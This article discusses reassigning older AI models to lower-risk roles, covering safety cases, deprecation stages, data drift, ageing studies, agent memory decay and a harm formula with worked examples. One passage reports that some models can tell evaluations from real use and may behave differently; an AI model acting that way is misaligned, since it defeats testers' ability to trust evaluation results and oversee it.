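# Moving older AI models into lower-risk roles: what safety assurance carries over and what must be tested again

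## What it means to redeploy an AI model, and what a safety assurance is

Redeploying an AI model means using it for a purpose other than the one for which somebody first assessed its safety. Organisations often have reason to do this, because developers release new models every few months and the older ones still work. The new job is often one that people think matters less, such as sorting internal mail instead of answering customers. Some of the safety evidence from the first job covers the second, but not all of it, as people might naturally assume. The reasons it carries over are mostly different from the reasons an old pump can safely be moved to lighter duty.

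Claude Opus 3 is a well-documented example. Anthropic released the model in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept it available to all paying users of its chat service and to developers who asked for access. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter, Claude's Corner, with a new essay every week for at least three months. Staff read each essay before posting it by hand. They do not edit the essays, and they promise "a high bar for vetoing any content". They also planned to vary the prompts, sometimes giving the model almost no prompt and sometimes giving it its own past entries or the news.

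The newsletter is a redeployment, while the chat service mostly continues the model's old job. A chat answer goes to one person who asked for it and can object to it, whereas an essay goes to any number of strangers who didn't ask for it. However, an employee reads every essay before it is published, which nobody does for every chat. The move therefore raises some risks and lowers others, and the reviewer accounts for most of the reduction. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a new round of safety tests, and one reviewed essay a week probably doesn't warrant one. If Anthropic let the model publish essays without review, it would have to reconsider whether new tests were needed, even though the model would be the same.

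### Why organisations keep older models

People usually give cost as the reason for redeploying older models, but it can also be a reason to switch them off. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost of keeping models available is roughly proportional to the number it serves. Older models are not necessarily cheaper for customers either. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Opus 5.5, released in autumn 2026, at $4 per million input tokens (a token is a short chunk of text, often part of a word). Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, costs $15.

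Companies have a financial reason to send simpler work to cheaper models. Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that token costs at many large clients had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month. "Not everything needs a Claude Opus 4.6," she said. But the cheaper model they choose may well be a new small one rather than an older one.

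Old models stay in place mainly because replacing them takes so much work. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Among those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it was close to a configuration change. For 45%, either performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or they went back to the old model. Engineers write instructions, tools and tests around the quirks of one model, and a better model can have different quirks. The trade site VKTR adds that companies also have to retrain staff and rewrite manuals.

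However, Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that most AI traffic on Vercel, a cloud company for web developers, runs on models less than two months old. Both findings can be true because the survey counts companies, while traffic data counts requests and could be dominated by a few heavy users who switch models quickly. If that is the explanation, older models do a small share of the total work, spread over many organisations that have not changed their applications for a while.

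Familiarity matters too, partly because some users find a particular model more useful or more likeable than its successor. Anthropic said it chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were fond of it.

### Parameters, training and evaluation

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input. A large model has many billions of parameters. The program takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. In symbols, the model is a function *p*<sub>θ</sub>(next token | text so far), where θ stands for all the parameters.

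Training sets the parameters. The developer's software runs the model on an enormous quantity of existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Later rounds of training favour answers that people or other models rate highly, and much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from these rounds. When training ends, the parameters stay fixed, and ordinary conversations with users do not change them.

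Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to one kind of work. This changes the model's parameters, so strictly speaking the result is a different model, even if the owner keeps the same name. It also makes it harder for the owner to switch to another model. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for a shopping agent and later decided to do less fine-tuning, partly because, as its head of AI product Ren Zhang told VentureBeat, "when there's a new model, you have to now fine-tune again".

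Evaluation doesn't change the model's parameters. Testers run the model on chosen inputs under set conditions and score the outputs. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 3 of 1,000 test requests. That result describes its behaviour on those requests, in that wording, with those instructions and tools. To apply the result to real use, the testers must assume that real requests will resemble the test requests and that the model will treat them alike. The second assumption has become less certain. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release for an expert review chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and may change their behaviour accordingly.

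### The model and the system around it

People almost always use a model through a harness, the code that gives the model its instructions and controls which tools it can call. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that a company will probably see bigger differences from the harness than from the choice among the leading models. Box therefore tests models and harnesses in combination. The results apply to the combination tested, and the harness may change when the model is redeployed.

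The same goes for safeguards, the measures that stop harmful output or action. Developers train some of them into the model's parameters, and these stay with the model, though fine-tuning can disturb them. Others are separate from the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky biology requests to a powerful model, Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in the company's tests the number of biology requests diverted fell by about 85%. To a user, Fable 5 would have seemed more willing to talk about biology, although the change was in the classifier.

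This arrangement also gives older models work. When Fable 5 came out in June, certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic then released Opus 5, which made Opus 4.8 a superseded model, meaning one that is still in service after its developer has released a newer one. Opus 4.8 remained a stand-in, because Opus 5 passes it exchanges flagged as cybersecurity risks, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains. The older model therefore gets the requests that looked dangerous, which few people would expect of a model moved to lighter work. Axios reports that Fable 5's requests went to Opus 4.8 because it lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. Safety specialists call this an inability claim, because it rests on the model being too weak to do the harm.

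Opus 4.8 can have the same parameters when it answers ordinary customers and when it stands in for Opus 5. The two uses differ in deployment context, which is the users, inputs, tools, permissions, human checks and software around a model.

### What a safety case contains

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". A safety case is the document that sets out those grounds. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other industries where failures kill people adopted it later. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe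 "for a given application in a given operating environment".

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement such as "the model refuses requests of this kind". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, often a test result. The argument explains why the evidence is enough, and people leave this part out. Feakins and colleagues point to one published framework for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The omission matters a good deal in redeployment, because a test result stays true after a model moves to a new role but the reasoning that connected it to the old use no longer applies.

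Suppose a landlord uses a model to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine. In testing, the model puts 2 of every 100 urgent requests in the routine pile. A clerk rereads that pile each afternoon and catches nine out of ten of these mistakes, so about 2 in 1,000 urgent requests are missed, which the landlord decides is acceptably safe. Later, a newer model takes over repairs, and the old one is moved to sorting general enquiries from the website. Because this job seems less risky, nobody rereads the routine pile. But some tenants report gas leaks through the enquiry form. If the old error rate still holds for this different kind of message, 20 in 1,000 urgent messages are now missed, ten times the earlier rate.

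The landlord's claim was about a model, a stream of repair requests and a clerk. The model has not got worse, but the requests and the clerk are gone. A claim that the model is "safe" can't be tested unless it says what the model is for and who checks it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, writes in the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of how the parts interact.

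In older industries, a safety case begins with the first design work and stays in use until the system is scrapped. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI focus on the decision to release, and so amount to saying that a system is safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout the process, and that testing is one step among many. They acknowledge that AI researchers also propose monitoring after release. If this criticism is right, it is a serious problem for redeployment, because a safety case written for the original release has no obvious place for a new role assigned two years later.

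### Active, legacy, deprecated, retired

People sometimes look at an old model's official status to decide whether it is still fit for use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines four stages. Anthropic fully supports and recommends an active model. A legacy model will get no more updates and may be deprecated later. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic no longer recommends it and has named a replacement and set a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail.

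In practice, a superseded model can still be labelled active. After Opus 5 came out, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* listed Opus 4.8 as "Active (legacy)" and advised readers to consider moving to Opus 5. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, from the first half of 2026, listed Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 as active alongside the newer Opus 4.6. That version also defined "deprecated" differently, as closed to new customers, so if a company had used the word in its approval rules, their meaning would have changed without the company editing them. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for Claude models on the services they operate, and the same model can have a different status there.

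Retiring a model does not always end its use. Paying users can still talk to Opus 3, which is retired. Caswell (2026) notes in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies almost never delete retired models and that some retired models keep running behind the scenes. Anthropic has promised to preserve the parameters of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so any of them could return to service long after the people who tested it have moved on.

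All four stages concern supply and support, so an active model may be unsafe for a particular job, while a deprecated one may do its job harmlessly until it stops running. To judge whether a model is safe for a job, someone has to review the old safety case and identify which parts depend on the model, which on the old use, and which on the date of the test. In the landlord's case, the model's ability to read a tenant's message comes from its parameters, and the clerk was part of the old use. If the landlord's testers had reported that no known jailbreak (an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should stop) worked, that finding would depend on the date, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks.

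Whoever approves a redeployment can start by finding out what has become outdated around the model while its parameters stayed the same. They can then judge whether the new role is in fact lower-risk and establish what the law requires when the use changes. The next steps are to separate the old safety claims that still hold from those that no longer do, check whatever the organisation changed to fit the model to its role, and test the old safeguards against newer attacks. The approver can then design the re-evaluation, decide whether to approve the move, and monitor the model until it is withdrawn.

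## How a model ages when its parameters do not change

Engineers have good reason to move a worn machine to lighter work, because most mechanical parts fail from damage that builds up with use, and lighter loads slow that damage. In metal fatigue, for example, each cycle of loading lengthens tiny cracks until the part breaks under a load it carried easily when new. For many metal parts, the number of cycles to failure is roughly proportional to 1/σ<sup>*m*</sup>, where σ is the stress in each cycle and *m* is a constant for that kind of part. If *m* is 5, reducing the stress on a pump shaft to 80% of its former level roughly triples the number of cycles it has left, because 1/0.8<sup>5</sup> is about 3.

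The failure rate of a large batch of machines often follows a bathtub-shaped curve as they age. It starts high because a few machines have manufacturing defects and break early, stays low for years, then climbs again as parts wear out. An old pump is near that second climb, and lighter duty postpones it. Engineers also run new parts below their rating for the same reason, which they call derating. By a common rule of thumb, an electrolytic capacitor (a component of most power supplies) lasts twice as long for every 10°C cooler it runs. Lighter duty also leaves more margin, since a cracked shaft may be too weak for its old load but strong enough for the new one.

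A language model's parameters do not wear out with use. They stay fixed after training, so the ten-millionth answer comes from the same numbers as the first, and running the model half as often would not preserve them any better. Storage faults can corrupt the file, but unlike a worn pump shaft, it can be restored exactly from a copy.

### Faults that easier work does not repair

A model's faults are present from the day its training ends. Safety engineers call such faults systematic, meaning that they come from how the system was made and appear every time the same conditions occur. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so a particular input may cause a failure only some of the time, but the probability stays the same. Adding a second copy of the model as a backup, as one might with a pump, gives no protection against these faults because the copy has them too.

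The failure rate in a role depends on these fixed probabilities and on what people send. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the share of inputs of kind *i*, and *f*<sub>i</sub> the probability that the model fails on that kind. The overall failure rate is then

*F* = Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> *f*<sub>i</sub>

The shares make up the role's operational profile. Redeployment changes the shares and leaves every *f*<sub>i</sub> as it was.

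Suppose a model misfiles 1% of messages written in one language and 20% of messages that switch between two. In its old job, 1 message in 100 mixed languages, so it misfiled about 1.2% of messages. In its new job, the messages are shorter and simpler, but 20 in 100 mix languages, so it misfiles 4.8%. The model fails four times as often in the new job, even though a person might find that job easier. If the new job had no mixed messages, the rate would fall to 1%, but the model would still misfile 20% of any mixed messages that arrived later.

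The engineering idea of margin applies to models better than that of wear. A model that handles long legal letters will probably handle short ones. An engineer can calculate a shaft's margin from its load, but nobody can do this for a model, so testers have to measure its margin on the new inputs.

Some of the equipment around a model does wear. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020), a guide to building and maintaining machine-learning systems, lists ageing hardware among the causes of falling performance. Sensors get noisier or fail, and friction in a machine changes. A model that inspects parts through a scratched lens receives pictures unlike those in its training data. Lighter duty can help here, because a camera or processor that works less hard may last longer. The guide also describes the risk of a system update changing the units of a signal. If nobody notices,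 the model will make wrong predictions even if the sensor works properly.

### What changes around the model

The world keeps changing after training ends, which can change a model's inputs and the right answers to them. Specialists call this drift. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes it using *X* for the input and *Y* for the right answer. Drift can take several forms, all of which could affect the landlord's repair-sorting model from the previous section.

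In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *P*(*X*), changes, but the probability of each answer being correct for a given input, *P*(*Y*|*X*), stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones. In the landlord's case, covariate shift would occur if tenants began dictating their messages instead of typing them.

In label shift, some answers become more common, so *P*(*Y*) changes while *P*(*X*|*Y*) stays the same. This happens to a diagnostic model during an outbreak. It would happen to the landlord in a cold winter, when more requests are urgent but tenants still describe a burst pipe the same way.

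In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, so *P*(*Y*|*X*) is different. New clinical guidelines can change the right answers for a medical model. If a new law made damp an urgent repair, the landlord's model would still classify damp as routine, which was the correct answer when it was tested.

Label shift can make a model's risk estimates wrong without changing how it ranks patients, so a common kind of test, which checks only the ranking, misses the harm. Guan and colleagues describe a model that moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to one where 20% do. Suppose the model gives a patient a 30% risk, or odds of 0.43. The average odds at the first hospital are 0.11, so the patient's signs multiply the odds by about 3.9. At the second hospital the average odds are 0.25, and the same signs raise them to about 0.96, a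 risk of about 49%. The model's percentages are therefore too low there. Guan and colleagues also cite a study that followed seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their percentages became less accurate.

The sepsis model was moved to a different place, while the kidney models stayed in the same place as time passed. Guan and colleagues point out that the mathematics is the same, because in both cases the analyst compares two sets of data. A redeployed older model can have both problems at once, since its new inputs differ both from those in its old role and from those of its training years.

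Language models also become outdated because much of their factual knowledge comes from their training text. Without updates, a medical model may apply outdated diagnostic criteria or miss a new disease, as a model from before 2020 would miss COVID-19. Giving the model current documents with each question helps when they contain the answer.

The model's users also change. A clerk who has seen the model get a thousand messages right may reread its work less carefully. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. A provider may also replace a hosted model with one that has different parameters but the same name.

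### Two early attempts to measure the loss

*Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure of how fast language models lose accuracy. Luu and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by today's standards, on labelled text from different periods. They then scored every copy on the same test set, drawn from a single period, so that differences in test difficulty would not be mistaken for effects of a model's age.

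Call the period of the training data *t*′ and the period of the test *t*, and let *S*(*t*′→*t*) be the model's score. The measure is

*D*(*t*′→*t*) = −(*S*(*t*′→*t*) − *S*(*t*→*t*)) × sign(*t*′ − *t*)

The part in brackets compares the model with one whose training data come from the same period as the test. The sign is −1 if the training data are older than the test and +1 if they are newer. Suppose the landlord tries five models on messages from 2024, with these invented scores out of 100:

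| Year of training data | Score on 2024 messages | *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 72 | −8 |
| 2023 | 75 | −5 |
| 2024 | 80 | 0 |
| 2025 | 77 | +3 |
| 2026 | 72 | +8 |

For the 2022 model, *D* = −(72 − 80) × (−1) = −8. Counting an older model's loss as negative makes the points rise from left to right. Otherwise, the losses on both sides of 2024 would be positive, and a straight line through them would be almost flat. The line of best fit has a slope of 4, so the models lose about 4 points for each year between their training data and the test. Luu and colleagues repeat this for every test period and average the slopes. They call the average the temporal degradation score.

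The losses varied widely from task to task. Most are measured in points of F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, given here on a scale of 100. Models lost 7.72 points a year when telling from a tweet whether an American politician was a Republican or a Democrat. They lost 5.46 points for each period of mismatch when naming the publisher of a news article, and only 0.26 a year when predicting the star rating of a restaurant review, about a thirtieth of the steepest rate. The rates differed even among Twitter tasks, with a loss of 0.96 for deciding whether a name in a tweet belonged to a person, an organisation or a place.

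In the politics task, a model fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on that year's tweets and 48.4 on those from 2020, which is about what guessing would score. Label shift explains part of the drop. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the reverse was true. Luu and colleagues gave the model further training on unlabelled tweets from 2020, which raised its score only to 50.8. Fine-tuning on labelled tweets from 2020 raised it to 78.0. So a model trained on recent text may still need recent labelled examples.

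This measure compares an old model with a fresh one, so it gives the cost of not replacing the model. An approver who wants to reuse a safety case has a different concern, which is whether the model still does as well as it did in its own tests. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured something closer to that. They divided a model's error at a later date by its error at the time of training:

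*E*<sub>rel</sub>(*dT*) = *MSE*(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *dT*) / *MSE*(*t*<sub>0</sub>)

*MSE* is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between prediction and outcome, and *dT* is the model's age in days. A value of 2 means the error has doubled since training.

They used 32 datasets from four fields: the weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 American airports and the closing prices of 11 shares. They applied four standard kinds of model to each dataset: a penalised linear regression, a random forest, a boosted ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network. They simulated 20,000 deployments with random starting dates and trained each model on the preceding year of data. They left out datasets with abrupt jumps and kept only models that predicted well at first. Even so, performance degraded in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs.

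The decline was often uneven. Some models got worse gradually, while others did well for a year and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the typical error hardly changed but the errors became more spread out, which an average would have hidden. Two models could also age quite differently on the same data. In one case, the neural network began to fail after about a year, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout.

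A fixed model gives the same predictions for the same inputs. If its error has grown, the inputs or the right answers must have changed, even if the change is too subtle to see on a chart. The choice of model determines how much that change increases the error. Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is separate from drift and that its true causes lie in the models, but their evidence shows only that drift doesn't always harm a model and that an analyst can't predict the harm from the data alone.

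Both studies are dated. One used a small language model, and the other used small forecasting models trained on a single year of data. A current language model is trained on vastly more text and can use up-to-date facts supplied in its instructions, so the rates of decline in these studies are no guide to a model from 2025. The wide difference between tasks is more likely to hold, because it comes largely from how fast the subject matter changes.

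### Two and eight years on in hospitals

Xiong, Guo and colleagues studied the problem over a longer period in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (January 2026). They built models that use health records to predict whether a patient with a mental health diagnosis will attempt suicide within a year. The records, from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, begin in 2005 and span both the pandemic and a change in the codes that American doctors use for diagnoses. The researchers then tested the models on patients at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina.

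They scored the models by AUC, short for area under the curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who did attempt suicide than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. The study defines an "aging effect" for a model that is Δ years old:

*A*(Δ) = average over years *t* of (AUC<sub>*t*</sub> − AUC<sub>*t*−Δ</sub>) / (AUC<sub>*t*</sub> − 0.5)

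Here AUC<sub>*t*</sub> is the AUC of a model newly trained in year *t*, and AUC<sub>*t*−Δ</sub> is the AUC of a model trained Δ years earlier, both tested on patients from year *t*. Dividing by AUC<sub>*t*</sub> − 0.5 expresses the loss as a share of the newer model's advantage over random guessing. If the newer model has an AUC of 0.80 and the older one 0.77, the loss is 0.03 out of 0.30, or 10%.

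Within the Boston hospitals, the loss depended heavily on how the researchers built the model. A model that pooled data from all earlier years lost 5.14% after two years and 12.1% after eight. One that used only one year's data lost more than 17% after eight. The researchers' method, ADAPT, combines models from past years with the current one and guards against the worst plausible mixture of them. It lost 2.57% after two years and 7.65% after eight.

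Results were more mixed for models moved to Duke. ADAPT lost 2.64% after two years, almost the same as in Boston, while the single-year model lost 11.5%. Another method, TransGLM, which borrows from the past years most similar to the current one, lost 5.67% after two years and 24.8% after eight, more than the 18.0% it lost after eight years in Boston.

These percentages don't include any performance lost in the move from Boston to Duke, because the fresh model used for comparison at Duke had also been moved from Boston. The study's other results hint at that loss, but they are inconsistent. When training and test data came from the same year, ADAPT's average AUC was slightly higher at Duke than in Boston, perhaps because the quality of the records differed. But on patients from 2020, ADAPT models trained on earlier years averaged 0.800 at Duke and 0.881 in Boston.

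A model with a low aging effect can still be a poor model. The smallest eight-year losses, 5.16% in Boston and 1.77% at Duke, came from Maximin, a very cautious method whose predictions were weak from the start. In its worst year, a newly trained Maximin model had an AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.833 for ADAPT. AUC also depends only on how patients are ranked, so it would not reveal the fault in the sepsis example, where the ranking is right but the percentages are wrong.

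### Memory that accumulates

The models in these studies kept no record of earlier cases. Many current systems do, because they work as agents that carry out tasks over many sessions, using tools and keeping notes. These notes change while the model's parameters stay fixed. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, May 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark for measuring how such agents age, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

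Compression causes errors when the agent shortens its notes and drops a detail that somebody later needs, such as when it replaces the dose of a medicine with "a daily medication". Interference occurs when similar entries accumulate and the agent retrieves the wrong one, such as John Smyth's record instead of John Smith's. The paper uses "revision" for errors that occur when a fact changes and the agent doesn't update it properly, so a cancelled subscription still counts as active. Maintenance errors occur when routine operations damage the memory, such as when a regular Tuesday appointment disappears after somebody reorganises the store.

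To create these conditions, the researchers wrote a program that generates long invented histories. It plants facts, changes some of them later, adds others that are easy to confuse with them, and tests the model on them many sessions later. The program tracks every fact, so the current correct answer is always available. The histories imitate seven kinds of work, including that of a research assistant, a personal assistant with a budget and a software developer's helper. The researchers tested 14 models in about 400 runs of 8 to 200 sessions each.

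With a crude method of compression, the research assistant lost half its ability to recall details from papers within 4.9 to 7.9 sessions, depending on the model. When told to compress more carefully, OpenAI's GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120B kept more than half of that ability throughout the run. The small model Qwen3-8B did no better, falling to half in 5.9 sessions, compared with 6.2 under the crude method.

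Larger models were not reliably better at keeping a running total. When the personal assistant had to track a budget through many changes, gpt-oss-120B, which has about 120 billion parameters, was off by 124 on average, while a 14-billion-parameter model was off by 64. GPT-4o was off by 227. One missed change makes every later total wrong. The paper suggests storing the total explicitly or recalculating it from time to time.

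Maintenance could make a model's recall drop suddenly. After the researchers flushed the history in one scenario, the recall score of gpt-oss-120B fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of Google's Gemma4-31B with careful compression fell by 0.50. A few models showed no loss, in some cases because their scores were already low.

The most important finding for safety is a problem that ordinary monitoring, such as checking only for rule-breaking, would miss. The personal assistant's figures became less accurate, even though it almost never broke its user's explicit rules and still talked about budgets and preferences in the expected way.

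AgingBench also helps to locate the fault by testing the agent on the same questions under three conditions. First the agent works normally. Then it receives the relevant entries from its own notes, which removes retrieval errors. Finally it receives the true facts, which also removes errors in the notes. Suppose the agent answers 40%, then 55%, then 90% of the questions correctly. Of the 60 points it lost when working normally, 15 came from retrieval errors, 35 from errors in the notes, and 10 from failing to use the facts it was given. A better search tool would therefore recover at most a quarter of the loss.

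One agent using GPT-4o-mini kept files that scored 0.85 for accuracy, but it scored only 0.15 for recall because it looked up too little before answering. The most capable model also did not always hold up best. Among four Claude models in the same coding tool, Opus 4.7 had the lowest score on the software tests, 0.67, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 had the highest, 0.89.

These numbers come from invented histories, and many of the runs lasted only 8 to 12 sessions, so they don't predict how long a particular office assistant will remain reliable. But they show that somebody has to decide what happens to an agent's memory when it changes jobs. Wiping the memory removes accumulated errors along with any corrections that the agent's good record depended on, while keeping it brings the old role's facts into the new one. In a later revision of the benchmark, one model builds up the memory and another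 takes over the writing partway through. The test measures how many more facts disappear than in an identical run without the change. An older model that inherits a newer model's notes would be in much the same position.

Memory is also the only area where lighter use may slow a model's aging, somewhat as it slows wear in a pump. Losses from compression and interference grow as sessions accumulate, so an agent with one session a week should develop problems later than one with ten a day. But changes in the outside world, such as a cancelled subscription, can make the agent's notes wrong however rarely it is used.

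### Where ageing is slow

Some work changes so little that an old model can do it for years. Studer and colleagues contrast the stock market, where data change constantly, with the appearance of elephants, which won't change much in the next few years. The restaurant reviews also changed little, as people who enjoyed a meal in 2019 described it much as they had in 2014.

Performance can also hold steady on text about settled matters. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models predicted new text from different sources after the models' release. Performance was stable on new Wikipedia articles and gradually declined on BBC news. When GPT-4o classified about 500 samples from the two sources, it rated almost 98% of the Wikipedia samples as historical and 92% of the BBC samples as recent. A new Wikipedia article about the history of India, for example,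 mostly contains old information. Stronger models tended to decline faster. One possible reason is that a model with a higher starting score has further to fall, much as Maximin's small losses partly reflected its low starting point.

This gives an approver a reasonable way to guess how fast a model will age in a new role. If the message contains everything needed for the answer, as when a model converts dates to a standard format, little can go out of date. A model that answers questions about current tax rates from its training alone could be wrong the day after a budget. Many jobs that people consider minor, such as answering staff questions about office policy, also depend on facts that can change.

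### Whether "ageing" is the right word

The evidence partly supports the objection that a frozen model doesn't age and that the word encourages people to treat it like a worn machine. Wear goes in one direction, but models in the study by Luu and colleagues did badly on text from before their training data as well as after it. The politics model fine-tuned on 2020 tweets scored only 45.8 on tweets from 2015. Wear also doesn't reverse with the seasons, whereas Vela and colleagues found errors that rose and fell over a 365-day cycle in the airport and clinic data.

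The word "ageing" can also mislead people about testing. Inspecting an old pump will reveal a worn bearing, but an organisation that reruns the original tests on a frozen model will get the original results, apart from chance variation, because neither the model nor the tests have changed. The loss in performance would appear only on current inputs marked against current answers, so the organisation could mistake good results on the old tests for proof that the model hasn't aged.

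"Ageing" is a fair description of a model even when its parameters do not change. An organisation relies on the whole system, including its memory and its users, and that system tends to get worse over time if nobody maintains it. The model can also go out of date, as a perfectly preserved map does when a bridge it shows has gone. Moving the model to a lower-risk role doesn't correct its outdated information. The date on which somebody last checked the model's answers against current ones is therefore more useful to an approver than its release date.

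## Judging whether the new role is in fact lower-risk

People who call a role lower-risk usually mean that each mistake does less harm, as a misfiled email does less harm than a wrongly refused insurance claim. But the harm a model does in a month also depends on how many mistakes it makes and how many are caught in time. An approver can therefore break "lower-risk" into six smaller questions and answer most of them by counting or looking something up.

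### Six questions about a role

A role's risk depends partly on how much harm one error does, whether measured in money, time, health or anything else the organisation decides to count. The typical error and the worst plausible one need separate estimates, because they can differ enormously within the same job.

Logs from whoever does the job now will usually show how many cases the model will handle. Simple jobs often come in large numbers, which is one reason organisations automate them.

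The risk of a role depends partly on how likely someone is to catch an error before it does harm. That person could be a reviewer, or a colleague who receives a misdirected email and forwards it to the right person the same morning.

The risk of a role depends partly on whether someone can undo an error that gets through. Sorting email is lower-risk than writing to customers in this respect, because a clerk can move a misfiled email to the right folder the next week, but nobody can call back a letter that a customer has already read.

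The risk of a new role depends partly on who will bear the model's errors. An accountant who gets bad tax advice from a chatbot will probably spot it, while someone who has just arrived in the country may act on it. Vulnerability raises the harm of an error and also lowers the chance that anyone catches it. Errors may also affect people who have never used the system.

The risk of a new role depends partly on what the model can do with its tools and permissions. If it can only label emails, the worst a misreading can directly cause is a wrong label. If it can also reply, the same misreading could send one customer's medical details to another. The approver needs a list of everything the model can do, including permissions left over from the old role that the new one doesn't need.

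### A worked example

For an ordinary month, a short formula combines most of these answers:

*H* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *h*

The total harm is *H* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *h*, where *N* is the number of cases, *e* is the share the model gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that people catch, and *h* is the average harm from each error they miss. *h* depends partly on how reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. What the model can reach mostly affects the worst case, which the formula handles badly.

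Suppose an insurer uses a model to draft 10,000 claims decisions a month, and the model gets 0.5% of them wrong. Claims handlers read every draft and catch 95% of the errors. Each error they miss does 100 units of harm to a customer, where a unit might be a pound. A newer model then takes over the claims, and the insurer gives the old one a job that sounds much safer, sorting a million incoming emails a month into folders. It puts 1% in the wrong folder. Staff notice 10% of these errors early enough to prevent a delay, and each of the rest does 1 unit of harm.

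| | Claims | Emails | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | × 100 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 1% | × 2 |
| Share of errors missed | 5% | 90% | × 18 |
| Missed errors | 2.5 | 9,000 | × 3,600 |
| Harm per missed error | 100 | 1 | ÷ 100 |
| Total harm | 250 | 9,000 | × 36 |

Total harm rises 36-fold. Each missed error does a hundredth as much harm, but there are a hundred times as many cases, so these two changes cancel out. The increase comes from the doubled error rate and, to a much greater extent, the loss of checking. If the insurer halved the model's error rate, total harm would still be 4,500. To bring it back to 250, staff would have to catch 97.5% of the misfiled emails.

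The 1% error rate has to be measured by testing on the new inputs, but a rough guess is enough at this stage, because even at a tenth of that rate the new role would cause 3.6 times as much harm as the old one.

The new role is nevertheless safer for an individual customer. The expected harm is 0.009 units per email and 0.025 per claim, so a customer who sends an email faces about a third of the risk of one who makes a claim. The email job is lower-risk in this sense, but the insurer's approver is responsible for all million emails and has to consider the total harm as well.

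The move may still be worth approving even though total harm rises, because the relevant comparison is with whatever sorts the email now. If clerks currently misfile 2% of it and nobody catches their mistakes, they cause 20,000 units of harm a month, and the model would cut that by more than half. The comparison with the old role shows only whether the insurer can justify lighter safety work by arguing that the new job matters less, and in this example the insurer can't.

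### What the sum leaves out

The average harm of 1 unit could easily be wrong, because a few serious cases can dominate an average. Suppose 1 in 100 of the missed emails comes from someone whose home has flooded, and each of those delays does 200 units of harm. The average rises to about 3 and the total to about 27,000. An approver who looked at a few dozen typical emails might not see any from people with flooded homes.

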